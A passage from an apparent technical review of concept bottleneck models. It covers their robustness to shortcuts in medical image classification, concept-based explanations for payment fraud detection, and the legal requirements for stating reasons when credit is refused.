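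Yang and colleagues tested KnoBo on ten datasets with deliberate shortcuts. In one, all the training images for a given diagnosis came from one hospital, in either Barcelona or Vienna, and the test images for that diagnosis came from the other. The other datasets used features such as sex, age, race, skin colour and the patient's position during the X-ray. They also tested KnoBo on ten datasets without deliberate shortcuts. The table compares KnoBo's average accuracy with that of a standard image network (a vision transformer) fine-tuned on the same tasks.

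| Images | Model | Shortcut as in training | Shortcut reversed | No deliberate shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Standard network | 96.7% | 17.0% | 70.2% |
| Chest X-rays | KnoBo | 89.7% | 58.8% | 73.1% |
| Skin lesions | Standard network | 95.6% | 47.6% | 84.3% |
| Skin lesions | KnoBo | 86.0% | 71.9% | 78.1% |

(The 71.9% is the average of the five separate results. Yang and colleagues' own summary gives 70.5%.)

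Each shortcut test had two equally common answers, so guessing would score 50%. The standard network scored 17%, so it mostly followed the shortcut. KnoBo did far better, especially on the two-hospital test, where it scored 77.5% against the standard network's 10.0%. But its average on the reversed X-rays was not much better than guessing, and it scored only 39% when the shortcut was age and 45% when it was position. KnoBo also lost about six points on skin images without a deliberate shortcut, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the smaller and poorer data behind its skin concepts.

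The prior on the weights explains little of this benefit. Removing it lowered the overall score, which averages performance with and without deliberate shortcuts, from 73.7 to 71.7 for X-rays and from 78.2 to 78.1 for skin images. Much of the benefit on X-rays seems to come from the concept labels. A network that learned from the same labels but did not have to predict through concepts reached 55.1% on the reversed X-rays. It reached only 59.1% on the reversed skin images, so the bottleneck seems to have mattered more there.

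### Ranking concepts as a clinician does

KnoBo's prior gives the direction of a concept's effect but not its importance. Pang, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models*, specify importance but not direction. For each diagnosis, they rank every concept as high, middle or low in importance and train the model to match the ranking.

During training, the procedure sets one concept's values to zero, runs the outcome predictor again and measures Δ, the size of the change in the probability of the diagnosis. A concept with a high rank adds 1 − Δ to the training loss, one with a low rank adds Δ, and one with a middle rank adds nothing. A multiplier λ weights these terms relative to the usual errors on concepts and diagnoses.

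Pathologists recognise an eosinophil, a type of white blood cell, by its red granules, and cell shape hardly matters. Suppose a model gives an image a 0.9 probability of being an eosinophil, and this drops to 0.3 without granule colour and to 0.8 without cell shape. Granule colour then adds 0.4 to the loss and cell shape adds 0.1, so training pushes the model to rely more on colour and less on shape. Because Δ ignores direction, the model still has to learn from the data that red granules make an eosinophil more likely.

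A pathologist looked at 50 cell images and ranked 11 concepts for each of five cell types. Pang and colleagues then compared models with and without this ranking as guidance, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the classes. On new images from the original source, the models scored above 99 on average either way. The team also tested them on two collections, Scirep and RaabinWBC, that used other stains and imaging devices. For one network design, they included a control with the guidance applied at random. The scores on Scirep were 66.3 without guidance, 67.4 with random guidance and 70.5 with the pathologist's ranking. On RaabinWBC, they were 54.5, 52.7 and 58.4.

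For skin lesions, Pang and colleagues took the ranking from the discussion in the paper that introduced SkinCon. They tested on Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a collection with varied skin tones and uncommon diseases. Across six network designs, the ranking raised F1 on DDI by 1.3 to 4.4 points and changed it little on images from the original source. With the simplest design, F1 rose from 58.9 to 60.1 on DDI and from 76.6 to 77.1 on the original source.

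The random control is a good idea, and its result suggests that the content of the ranking mattered. But the margins of error are wide. On RaabinWBC, the 95% interval is 58.4 ± 5.6 with the ranking and 54.5 ± 3.1 without it.

A later reimplementation gives more reason for doubt. He, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification*, added the ranking method to their own models as a point of comparison. These are their F1 scores on images from outside the original source:

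| Test images | Network | Without ranking | With ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDI (skin) | VGG16 | 58.7 | 56.0 |
| DDI (skin) | ResNet34 | 59.1 | 58.5 |
| Scirep (blood cells) | VGG16 | 70.9 | 67.4 |
| Scirep (blood cells) | ResNet34 | 69.3 | 69.4 |
| RaabinWBC (blood cells) | VGG16 | 50.1 | 51.9 |
| RaabinWBC (blood cells) | ResNet34 | 27.1 | 10.2 |

The ranking clearly helped in only one of the six comparisons, and four scores fell. He and colleagues do not discuss this or give margins of error. Still, Pang and colleagues also used VGG16 with a linear outcome predictor, and on DDI it improved in their study but got worse in this one. The method can't yet be relied on to make a model more robust.

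### Using more than the known concepts

Both methods restrict the model to concepts that someone has listed. Wang and colleagues object that clinicians don't know every relevant sign. Some of these researchers had earlier found that a model used "saber sheath trachea", an abnormally shaped windpipe, to recognise flare-ups of chronic lung disease. Wang and colleagues think most clinicians would leave this sign off a list of features for that task.

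Their models therefore have a side channel, a deliberate extra path that lets a model use information outside its concept set. Shortcuts can enter through the same path. One model that Yang and colleagues compared with KnoBo had the same concepts plus an unrestricted side channel. It scored only 30.6% on the reversed X-rays, though its concept detector also differed from KnoBo's.

Wang and colleagues propose two concept-credible models, which are meant to use helpful findings but not shortcuts. The simpler one, CCM RES, trains an ordinary bottleneck model and then trains a second network on the first model's errors. In the knee example, the bottleneck accounts for C and leaves U unexplained. Using the scanner doesn't help the second network unless the scanner is correlated with U, in which case the network can still learn the shortcut.

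The second version, CCM EYE, gives the outcome predictor both the known concepts and the features of a standard network, but penalises weights on the standard features more heavily. Let A be the sum of the absolute weights on those features, and B the square root of the sum of the squared weights on the known concepts. The penalty is

A + √(A² + B²)

A weight of 1 on a single known concept adds 1 to the penalty, while the same weight on a single other feature adds 2. In the knee example, the penalty is about 2.4 for t = 0, 3.1 for t = 0.5 and 4 for t = 1. All these solutions fit the data equally well, so training selects t = 0, which has the smallest penalty. Wang and colleagues make the penalty as strong as they can without making the model significantly less accurate than a standard network on validation data. U keeps its weight because the model would be less accurate without it.

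This reasoning assumes that the shortcut doesn't affect the concept values and adds no information once the concepts are known. Nobody can test either assumption without knowing what the shortcut is.

The main experiment used the same collection of bird photographs as Koh and colleagues, with the amount of visual noise in the image as the shortcut:

| Model | Accuracy with the shortcut | Accuracy without it |
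|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 75.7% | 55.8% |
| Concepts only | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Concepts and side channel, no penalty | 76.0% | 69.7% |
| CCM RES | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| CCM EYE | 76.0% | 75.2% |

The concept-credible models were as accurate as the standard network while the shortcut held, and they stayed accurate when it disappeared.

The medical experiment is a less convincing test of domain knowledge. The models had to detect fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays, and Wang and colleagues made patient sex a shortcut by correlating it with the diagnosis at 0.65 in the training data. Their "known concepts" were 2,048 internal values from a network trained to recognise an enlarged heart, a related condition, and a doctor could not read or check these values. CCM EYE outperformed the alternatives as the researchers varied the correlation in the test data, but every model did much worse when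 the correlation was reversed.

*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) reports tests of a newer model, MixCEM, that also uses information from outside its concept set. In one test on bird images, the training data contained a misleading correlation and the concept set was incomplete. MixCEM beat an earlier model of this kind by more than ten points once the correlation was gone and all the concepts had been corrected. A different concept model did better than MixCEM when the concept set was complete and nobody corrected any concepts. Using outside information seems most worth the risk when the concept set is incomplete.

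### Whether the knowledge made the difference

Any restriction on a model leaves it less room to learn shortcuts, so a gain in robustness doesn't prove that the medical knowledge was correct. A better test is to keep the restriction and replace the knowledge with something meaningless.

Wang and colleagues did this in the bird experiment by replacing more and more of the concepts with random noise. Their models outperformed the alternatives until every concept was noise, when they did about as well as a standard network. The penalty therefore gave no protection without at least some relevant concepts. This is the clearest evidence that the knowledge itself matters, though it comes from a test on birds with an artificial shortcut.

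Yang and colleagues ran no such test on KnoBo. It would be useful to know how it performs with shuffled signs in its prior, or with random concepts. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that concepts made from random combinations of a network's internal values can predict almost as accurately as named ones. Given enough combinations, the outcome predictor can reconstruct the original values and ignore what the concepts are supposed to mean. Such a reconstruction would presumably also bring back the original network's shortcuts, so it probably doesn't explain KnoBo's gains on reversed data. KnoBo also outperformed models that used the same number of randomly chosen image features.

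The medical documents mattered less than the paper's title suggests. Without any documents, GPT-4's concepts scored 72.9 overall on X-rays and 77.7 on skin images, compared with 73.7 and 78.2 using PubMed. Concepts from textbooks scored 72.4 on X-rays, slightly worse than using no documents. GPT-4 had probably learned a lot of medicine already, so this comparison measures the value of searching the documents more than the value of medical knowledge.

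Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, compare an expert's links directly with learned ones. A radiologist marked the link between each of 11 concepts and six labels as strong, weak or absent. Their model, XpertCausal, works from diseases to findings. Each disease has some probability of producing each concept, and these probabilities combine as if the diseases acted independently:

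P(concept present) = 1 − (1 − λ) × (1 − η₁) × (1 − η₂) × …

Here λ is the chance that the concept appears without any of the listed diseases, and each η is the strength of the link from one of the patient's diseases to the concept. For example, if λ is 0.05 and the strengths are 0.5 for pneumonia and 0.4 for heart failure, a patient with both diseases has a 71.5% chance of showing opacities. The model then uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each disease from the detected concepts. Training can adjust the strength of the links the radiologist specified but can't add new ones.

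XpertCausal had an area under the ROC curve of 0.797, against 0.763 for the same model with freely learned links. The version with freely learned links also learned some strange ones, including a link of strength 0.46 from pneumothorax to "unremarkable", possibly because a report on a collapsed lung can still describe the heart as unremarkable.

This comparison is fairly clean, but it doesn't separate the effect of the radiologist's knowledge from the effect of simply having fewer links. The radiologist ruled out 45 of the 66 possible links, and Rafferty and colleagues did not try ruling out 45 at random. They also tested only on data from the same source as the training data.

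Correct knowledge may add nothing if the training data already contain it. Huang, Li and Lin (2026), in *DermKG*, wrote 20 rules from standard dermatology, such as "burrow" indicating scabies, and confirmed that all of them held in the training data. They then built the rules into a network of links between concepts and skin diseases. Balanced accuracy, the average share of each category that a model gets right, was 0.393 with the rules and 0.411 without them. The same model with no links scored 0.392, while the best conventional method scored 0.257. Most of the improvement therefore came from how they trained the model. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so there was no misleading correlation for the rules to correct.

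### Correct weights with unreliable detectors

Even perfect weights can't make up for a detector that fails at a new hospital. He et al. note that cytoplasm, the material around a cell's nucleus, is mostly blue in the original blood-cell images but pink in RaabinWBC. If a ranking makes the model rely more on colour, a change of stain could hurt its performance more. This might explain the drop from 27.1 to 10.2, though nobody has tested it.

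*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes an experiment that separates the two problems. The models had to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and in training the digit's colour indicated the answer. One model was structured to stop the colour concept from influencing the answer. When the researchers reversed the colours, it failed along with all the others, because its detector had learned to infer the digit from the colour. When they supplied the correct digit, its accuracy rose to about 90%, the largest improvement of any model.

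He and colleagues try to fix unreliable concepts with a few labelled images from the new site. As few as four per diagnosis can be enough, and nobody has to label the concepts. Their program looks for concepts whose detected values vary much more than they did on the original data. If a concept is unstable for more than half of the diagnoses, the program sets it to zero. If it is unstable for fewer diagnoses but normally signals one of them, the program doubles its value.

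With four images per diagnosis, this raised VGG16's F1 on DDI from 58.7 to 60.5 and ResNet34's on RaabinWBC from 27.1 to 35.9. Retraining ResNet34 on the same RaabinWBC images raised its score on that dataset to 72.6 but lowered its score on the original blood-cell images from 99.7 to 61.0. A hospital that only needs the model to work on its own images might reasonably prefer retraining.

Knowledge of how concepts relate to diagnoses can also help train the detector. In *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning with Class-Level Priors for Interpretable Medical Diagnosis*, Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues (2025) replace concept labels with an estimate of how often each concept occurs in each diagnosis, such as 97% for an atypical pigment network in melanoma. On blood cells, their bottleneck model had an F1 of 95.2, close to the 96.1 it reached with full labels. On a set of only 200 skin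 images, it scored 45.2, compared with 77.1 with full labels, which they attribute to the small dataset and inaccurate estimates. Another risk with an estimate as high as 97% is that almost no melanomas are marked as lacking the network, so the detector could learn to recognise melanoma from any features and report an atypical network each time.

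## Fraud patterns as concepts

Doctors can take many concepts, and their links to disease, from published criteria, but fraud investigators have no criteria as settled and work largely from experience. Much of what retailers and banks write down about fraud consists of rules for stopping payments. Researchers at Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software, tried to turn such rules into concept labels. Their results show how far a rule can differ from an analyst's judgment.

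### Rules, risk scores and analysts

*ARMS* (Aparício, Barata and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical screening system. A machine-learning model gives each payment a fraud score between 0 and 1. Specialists also write rules by hand, such as one that triggers when the amount is unusually high. Each rule accepts the payment, declines it or sends it to an analyst, and when rules conflict, the one with the highest priority applies. The company often learns that a payment was fraudulent only later, when the cardholder disputes it.

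Analysts therefore spend much of their time on payments that the model is unsure about. They can't work out where to look from a score of 0.6. A feature attribution helps with this, but it is expressed in terms of data fields. *Weakly Supervised Multi-task Learning for Concept-based Explainability* (Belém, Balayan and colleagues, 2021) contrasts the explanation "MCC=7801", a code for a type of merchant, with "Suspicious payment". An analyst can use the first only if they know what the code means and why it matters.

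The Singaporean bank OCBC uses a model to look for money mules, whose accounts receive stolen money and pass it on. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, report that charts of the model's SHAP values slowed analysts down. The bank now has a language model turn the ten largest SHAP values into a short written explanation, which analysts found easier to work with. These explanations can still cite only the detection model's 280 data fields.

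A fraud pattern groups the fields that an analyst would check together. In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023), three analysts took each possible reason to suspect or trust a payment, such as a suspicious address, and scored how much each field mattered to it from 0 to 4. Someone who reads "suspicious delivery" can go straight to the relevant fields and decide whether the suspicion is justified.

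### JOEL and the old rules

*Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge* (Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) describes JOEL, the first of Feedzai's concept models. The researchers worked with fraud analysts on a taxonomy of the patterns that analysts look for. Narrow patterns such as "malformed address" and "malformed name" belong to a broader concept, "suspicious billing shipping". The published results cover 12 concepts, nine for suspicious behaviour and three for legitimate.

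JOEL is a concept bottleneck model trained jointly, with equal weight on the fraud error and the concept error. Both errors are cross-entropies, which grow as the model gives less probability to the correct answer. If a payment has a suspicious delivery, the error for that concept is −ln(0.8), or 0.22, when the model gives it a probability of 0.8, and 1.61 when the probability is 0.2. Joint training can encourage leakage, and Balayan and colleagues acknowledge that a concept layer doesn't guarantee that the network uses the concepts' meaning.

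JOEL's bottleneck did not reduce its fraud detection compared with a similar network that predicted fraud and concepts side by side. The researchers trained 71 versions of each design. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 3% of legitimate payments, the best JOEL model caught 22.8% of fraud and the best side-by-side model caught 20.0%.

Getting concept labels was harder. The researchers had 9.3 million payments to an online retailer, about 2% of them fraudulent, but none had concept labels. They also had a record of which old rules each payment had triggered. With fraud specialists supervising, they drew up about 300 links from rules to concepts. For example, they linked the rule "User tried n different cards last week" to both "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment". A program then labelled every payment with the concepts linked to the rules it had triggered, without anyone reading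 the payments. This technique is called distant supervision.

Three in-house fraud experts also reviewed 1,561 payments and picked the concepts they saw in each. Balayan and colleagues used 1,000 of these to train the model further, a step they call human teaching, and kept 561 for testing. The table gives the AUC for each concept, which is the chance that the model scores a random payment with the concept above a random payment without it. An AUC below 0.5 means the model tends to score payments without the concept higher.

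| Concept | Rule labels | Analysts' labels, before teaching | Analysts' labels, after teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious items | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Suspicious IP address | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Suspicious billing shipping | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Suspicious delivery | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Suspicious email | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Suspicious payment | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Suspicious device | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
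| High-speed ordering | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Suspicious customer | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| All details match | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Nothing suspicious | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Good customer history | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Published mean | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

(The 12 figures in the last two columns actually average 0.53 and 0.60.)

The 0.84 mostly measures how well the network reproduces the rules. A rule is a calculation on payment data, so a network with similar data can learn it whether or not it captures what an analyst means. The same network did barely better than guessing when tested against the analysts' own labels.

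Old rules have weaknesses as a source of concepts. They were written to stop bad payments, not to describe everything unusual about an order. When no rule triggers, the program records the concept as absent, although an analyst might still notice it. The rules also covered concepts unevenly. Only five pointed to "suspicious delivery", and few pointed to any legitimate behaviour, because a company has little reason to write a rule for an ordinary order. The three legitimate concepts all scored below 0.5 on the analysts' labels. JOEL tended to report a good customer history for customers who, according to the analysts, didn't have one.

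The analysts' labels aren't a perfect standard either. In a small trial without explanations, the three analysts were right about fraud only 60% to 64% of the time. Balayan and colleagues don't report how often the analysts agreed on concepts, and suggest that differences between them may explain why teaching made the model worse at predicting four concepts. The test set had only 561 payments and no margins of error are reported, so some of these changes could also be due to chance.

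The teaching result is still useful. Training on a thousand payments labelled by analysts raised the score for "suspicious items" from 0.29 to 0.71, an improvement that training on 9.3 million rule-labelled payments had not produced. Rules seem to be an easy way to start training, but a poor substitute for analysts' labels.

### Mixing rule labels with analysts' labels

Belém and colleagues looked for a better way to combine the two sources, using 14 concepts and about 6 million payments. They compared the labels with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels that both sources gave by the number that at least one gave. If the rules indicate "items", "customer" and "payment" and an analyst picks "customer" and "delivery", the index is 1/4. Overlap across the dataset was low.

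The best model trained on just the 842 payments labelled by analysts caught about 15% of fraud while wrongly flagging 5% of legitimate payments. Training on 4.8 million rule-labelled payments instead raised the share of fraud caught above 50% for most models, but the concept predictions got worse. The best approach was to train on the rule labels, freeze most of the network and adjust the last layers on the analysts' labels. Compared with using the 842 payments alone, this made fraud detection about five times as good and concept prediction about 9% better.

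Most of the improvement in fraud detection probably came from the larger dataset's millions of reliable fraud labels, which any model could have used, rather than from the rules. The rules made it possible to train a concept model on that dataset.

### Explaining a model without replacing it

A company may not accept a less accurate model to get concept-based explanations. In *ConceptDistil*, Bento, Moreira and colleagues (2022) compared models on 5.5 million retail payments. When each model wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate payments, a concept bottleneck model caught 60.6% of fraud, an ordinary neural network caught 65.6%, and LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, caught 68.3%.

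ConceptDistil therefore leaves the existing model alone and trains a second one to explain it. One part of the second model estimates six concepts, and another part assigns each concept a weight. Together they approximate the original fraud score:

approximate score = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + a₆c₆

Each c is the estimated probability of a concept, and each a is that concept's weight. The weights are positive, add up to 1 and change from payment to payment. An analyst can see which concepts a payment shows and how much each contributes to the score. The approximation differed from the original score by 0.03 on average for the neural network and by 0.09 for LightGBM.

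A close approximation doesn't prove that the original model uses these concepts, because the weights come from the full set of data fields. Leaving aside the other four concepts, suppose "suspicious device" has a value of 0.9 and "suspicious email" has a value of 0.1. Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give a score of 0.7, while weights of 0.25 and 0.75 give 0.3. The second model can match very different scores without changing either concept value, which makes the weights a kind of side channel. The formula also handles "good customer history" badly, because no weight can be negative and so a good history can never appear as a reason to lower the score.

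The concept labels were better than JOEL's. Analysts labelled 2,643 payments, and Bento and colleagues used 1,934 of them to train classifiers, called concept teachers, which could use information from during or after the original decision, including which rules had triggered and what an analyst had decided. The concept teachers then labelled the 460,000 payments used to train the explainer. The best concept detector reached a mean AUC of 0.78 on analysts' labels. JOEL reached 0.61, but with twice as many concepts and a different test set, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, using rules as one input among several looks more promising than taking labels from rules alone.

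The analysts' labels also show that some concepts are only weak signs of fraud. Analysts marked "suspicious delivery" in 31% of fraudulent payments and 20% of legitimate ones. "Suspicious device" was a better indicator, marked in 21% of fraudulent payments and 9% of legitimate ones. All these payments came from a sample that were difficult for the earlier fraud system to classify, so the concepts may be stronger evidence among ordinary payments. In difficult cases, "suspicious delivery" can help an analyst decide what to check, but it is little help in deciding whether the payment is fraudulent.

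*DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) adds links between the concepts. In one explanation, the absence of a good customer history makes several suspicious concepts more likely, and "suspicious device" contributes most to the fraud score. The user can ask how the score would change if one concept were present or absent, including the effect it has through other concepts. As with swelling in the knee model, the answer is about the model's score, not what would happen to the customer.

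Fraud experts could draw these links between concepts, but Moreira and colleagues used algorithms that infer them from data. The links made little difference to the measured results. When the model being explained was the neural network, a version of the explainer without links matched the network's fraud score and predicted the concepts about as well as the linked versions did.

The best version approximated the original score with an average error of less than 0.01, but it receives that score as an input. It identified concepts correctly about 82% of the time, but a program that always answered "absent" would have done about as well if the concepts were as rare as in Bento and colleagues' sample.

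The study does give another estimate of how much a bottleneck can reduce performance. On difficult payments, with 5% of legitimate ones wrongly flagged, a jointly trained bottleneck caught 47.5% of fraud, compared with 63.4% for the ordinary neural network. DiConStruct avoids this loss by leaving the original model in place, but it assumes that the concepts capture everything behind the model's score, which Moreira and colleagues call a strong assumption.

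### A concept bank for anonymised payments

Feedzai's datasets are private. Outside researchers often use IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of about 590,000 online payments in which the meaning of many fields is hidden. *Deployment-Oriented Interpretable Fraud Detection via Hybrid Explainable Boosting Machines with Concept–Raw Fusion* (2026), by two researchers at Konkuk University in Seoul, describes 63 concept variables for this dataset.

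The variables cover the timing of payments, a customer's history, new or reused details, missing information and unusual amounts. For example, one variable divides the current amount by the customer's previous average plus one. If the average was $49 and the new payment is $300, the result is 6. Another counts how often other customers have used the same device. The researchers call these variables "causal" only in the sense that each calculation uses information available at the time of the payment.

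These are engineered summaries, not concepts a model learned from labels. A fixed formula computes each value, so there is no concept detector to train and no analyst's judgment to imitate. This avoids JOEL's problem with unreliable labels. But a formula can only show that an amount is six times the usual one, and someone still has to decide whether that is suspicious. Intervention is also much less useful, since an analyst has no reason to correct a count unless the underlying record is wrong.

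The researchers put the variables into an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results. An analyst can see from a curve how much each value adds to the score. The researchers trained the models on the earliest 70% of payments and tested them on the last 15%. The table reports the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which summarises what share of flagged payments are fraudulent as a model catches more of the fraud. Random guessing would score about 0.035, the fraud rate.

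| Model | PR-AUC |
|---|---|
| Concept variables only | 0.189 |
| Eight raw fields only | 0.372 |
| Concept variables and eight raw fields | 0.407 |
| XGBoost (black box) | 0.478 |
| CatBoost (black box) | 0.489 |

Eight raw fields performed about twice as well as all 63 concept variables. Adding the concepts to those fields raised the score by 0.035, or by about 0.03 when the researchers removed test customers who had also appeared earlier. So the concepts contain some extra information in a form that a simple model can use, but they leave out a lot.

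Anonymisation explains at least part of this. The dataset has no customer number, so the researchers treated payments with the same two card fields, address region and email domain as coming from one customer. This can merge two people who share all four details or split one person whose details change. The address is a code, so nobody can check whether it is malformed or belongs to a parcel-forwarding company. That leaves mostly counting, comparing amounts and noting what is missing. Ten of the 63 variables describe missing information, and removing them lowered the combined model's score from 0.407 to 0.398.

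The two most influential inputs in the combined model were C1 and C14, raw fields whose meaning is hidden. An analyst can see how much C1 added to a score but not what C1 represents, so the researchers call the model only partly interpretable in meaning. *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection* (2018), an earlier case study, found that a field nobody can explain weakens any explanation that uses it. The poor result for concepts alone is therefore weak evidence of how concepts would perform at a bank that knows what its fields mean.

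Another problem is that one of the leading concept variables numbers the days from the start of the dataset, and every test payment happened later than every training payment. The model was trained on none of the test days, so its curve for them was a guess. Removing all the timing variables raised the score slightly, from 0.407 to 0.410.

### How fraud patterns age

Fraudsters change their methods to avoid detection, whereas moles don't change their appearance to avoid diagnosis. This can affect a fraud concept in more than one way. Suppose fraudsters used to send goods to empty houses and now use parcel lockers. Analysts may still mean the same thing by "suspicious delivery", but a detector trained on old orders will miss the new cases. If honest customers then start using lockers too, a locker becomes weaker evidence of fraud, and both the detector and the outcome predictor may need to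 change.

Aparício and colleagues say that fraud rules usually work well when a company introduces them and get worse as fraudsters adapt. Their program looked for rules that two companies could switch off, and it maintained the original performance with about half the rules at one company and a fifth at the other. Some of the discarded rules may always have been redundant, so this result doesn't show how many had become less effective. It does suggest a risk in JOEL's method, which can turn a useless rule into concept labels as easily as a good one.

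Fraud models can lose much of their accuracy on later data. In *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026), a model's average precision, a measure similar to PR-AUC, fell from 0.925 on validation data to 0.537 on a later period. Illegal transactions had also become rarer, which lowers average precision by itself. But ROC-AUC, which doesn't depend on how common they are, fell from 0.977 to 0.853, so the model had become worse at distinguishing illegal transactions from legal ones. According to *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (2026), a study of Bitcoin fraud, this can happen suddenly when a criminal service shuts down, a policy changes or criminals move to different infrastructure, making patterns in the payment network out of date.

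Results on the IEEE-CIS data are more mixed. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, trained models on the earliest 60% of payments and tested them on four later periods. More than half of the 376 data fields had shifted in each period, but he detected no change in how the fields related to fraud. A classifier trained on fraud labels did about as well as before. An isolation forest, which flags unusual payments without using fraud labels, lost 46% of its PR-AUC between the first and last periods. The fraud rate fell from 4.3% to 3.8% meanwhile, which probably explains only a small part of the loss. The drift seems to have affected which payments were unusual more than which patterns distinguished fraud.

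Explanations also degraded over time, though more slowly. Ozechi replaced the five fields that each explanation ranked highest with typical values and measured how much the isolation forest's score changed. This effect shrank by 9% over the four periods. When he applied the original model's explanations to updated models, they had only 72% to 77% of the effect of newly generated ones. A company that updates its model should therefore generate new explanations.

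An average over all payments can hide changes in the explanations for fraudulent ones. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) tracked monthly SHAP values on Sparkov, a set of simulated card payments. On a scale where 0 means no change, the explanations moved by 0.057 for fraudulent payments and 0.012 for all payments. This difference is a good reason to monitor fraud cases separately, although simulated payments can't show how quickly real fraudsters adapt.

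All of this evidence concerns rules, models or data fields. None of these studies had analysts relabel the same concepts months or years later, which would show whether a detector still matched their judgment. JOEL comes closest, because its result of 0.84 was measured on payments made at least two months after those used to choose the model. But the old rules also supplied the labels for these later payments, so the result shows only that the network could still predict which rules would trigger.

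## Reasons for refusing credit as concepts

US law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before lenders used machine learning. The industry therefore already has a vocabulary of terms such as "length of employment" and "delinquent credit obligations". These terms work as concepts because a loan officer can find them in an applicant's file. Unlike a fraud analyst's patterns, they also have to meet legal standards. The applicant is usually the one who reads them.

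### What the law asks of a reason

A US lender uses an adverse action notice to state its main reasons for refusing credit or worsening its terms. The duty to give reasons comes from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Regulation B implements. A lender has 30 days to respond to a complete application. If it refuses, it must give its reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them.

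Regulation B requires the reasons to be specific and to be the principal ones. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which issues the regulation, gives more detail in its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason.
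- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against someone. "Length of residence" is acceptable in place of "too short a period of residence".
- If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must say so, even if its connection with repaying a loan is unclear.

The rule about the car makes lending different from medicine. The developer of a skin-cancer model can drop a concept that makes no sense to dermatologists, but a lender that scores an odd factor has to report it and can't substitute something that sounds more sensible. The sample form that comes with Regulation B lists common reasons, but Appendix C warns lenders not to tick the closest one if it isn't the real reason. For example, a lender that looks only at references from banks should write "insufficient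 bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

In a 2022 circular, the CFPB confirmed that lenders using complex algorithms must still give applicants specific reasons for refusing credit. Its 2023 circular, summarised in Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications* (2023), gave "purchasing history" as an example of a reason that is too vague. The lender would have to add details such as the type of shop or the goods purchased.

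The CFPB withdrew both circulars in 2025, along with much of its other guidance, and then changed Regulation B. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the new rule took effect on July 21, 2026. It removed the test for policies that unintentionally harm a protected group, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special-purpose credit programmes. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons did not change, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Lenders no longer have an official example of a reason that is too vague, although "purchasing history" is still just as vague.

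Congress wanted the notices to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders who must explain themselves are less likely to discriminate. It also wanted them to show applicants where they fell short. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, contrast a typical notice, which gives what counted against the applicant ("Income insufficient for amount of credit requested"), with a counterfactual explanation, which gives a change that would have altered the result ("Had you earned $5,000 more, your request for credit would have been approved").

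Even a counterfactual can be hard to act on. Someone who changes jobs to earn another $5,000 also resets their length of employment, which may count against them in the same model.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people rights over automated decisions, but lawyers argued for years about whether these include a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice largely settled this in February 2025, in a case about the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused someone a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The EU's AI Act classes assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use of AI.

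### Grouping a credit file into reasons

Lenders have long organised credit files into a few broad categories. FICO, whose scores are widely used in the US, groups its data into payment history (35% of the score), amounts owed (30%), length of credit history (15%), new credit (10%) and credit mix (10%). Researchers call such groups subscales. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024) formally defines them as groups chosen by the modeller before training, with every data field in exactly one group.

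Choosing reasons is easy when each field adds a fixed number of points. The lender can compare the applicant's points with those of a successful applicant and report the largest shortfalls. But as Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) note in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, a traditional scorecard gives 85% utilisation (the share of available credit in use) the same points in a fifteen-year file with no missed payments as in a two-year file with recent ones. A more flexible model can treat these cases differently, but then it is less clear how much of the score is due to utilisation and how much to the missed payments.

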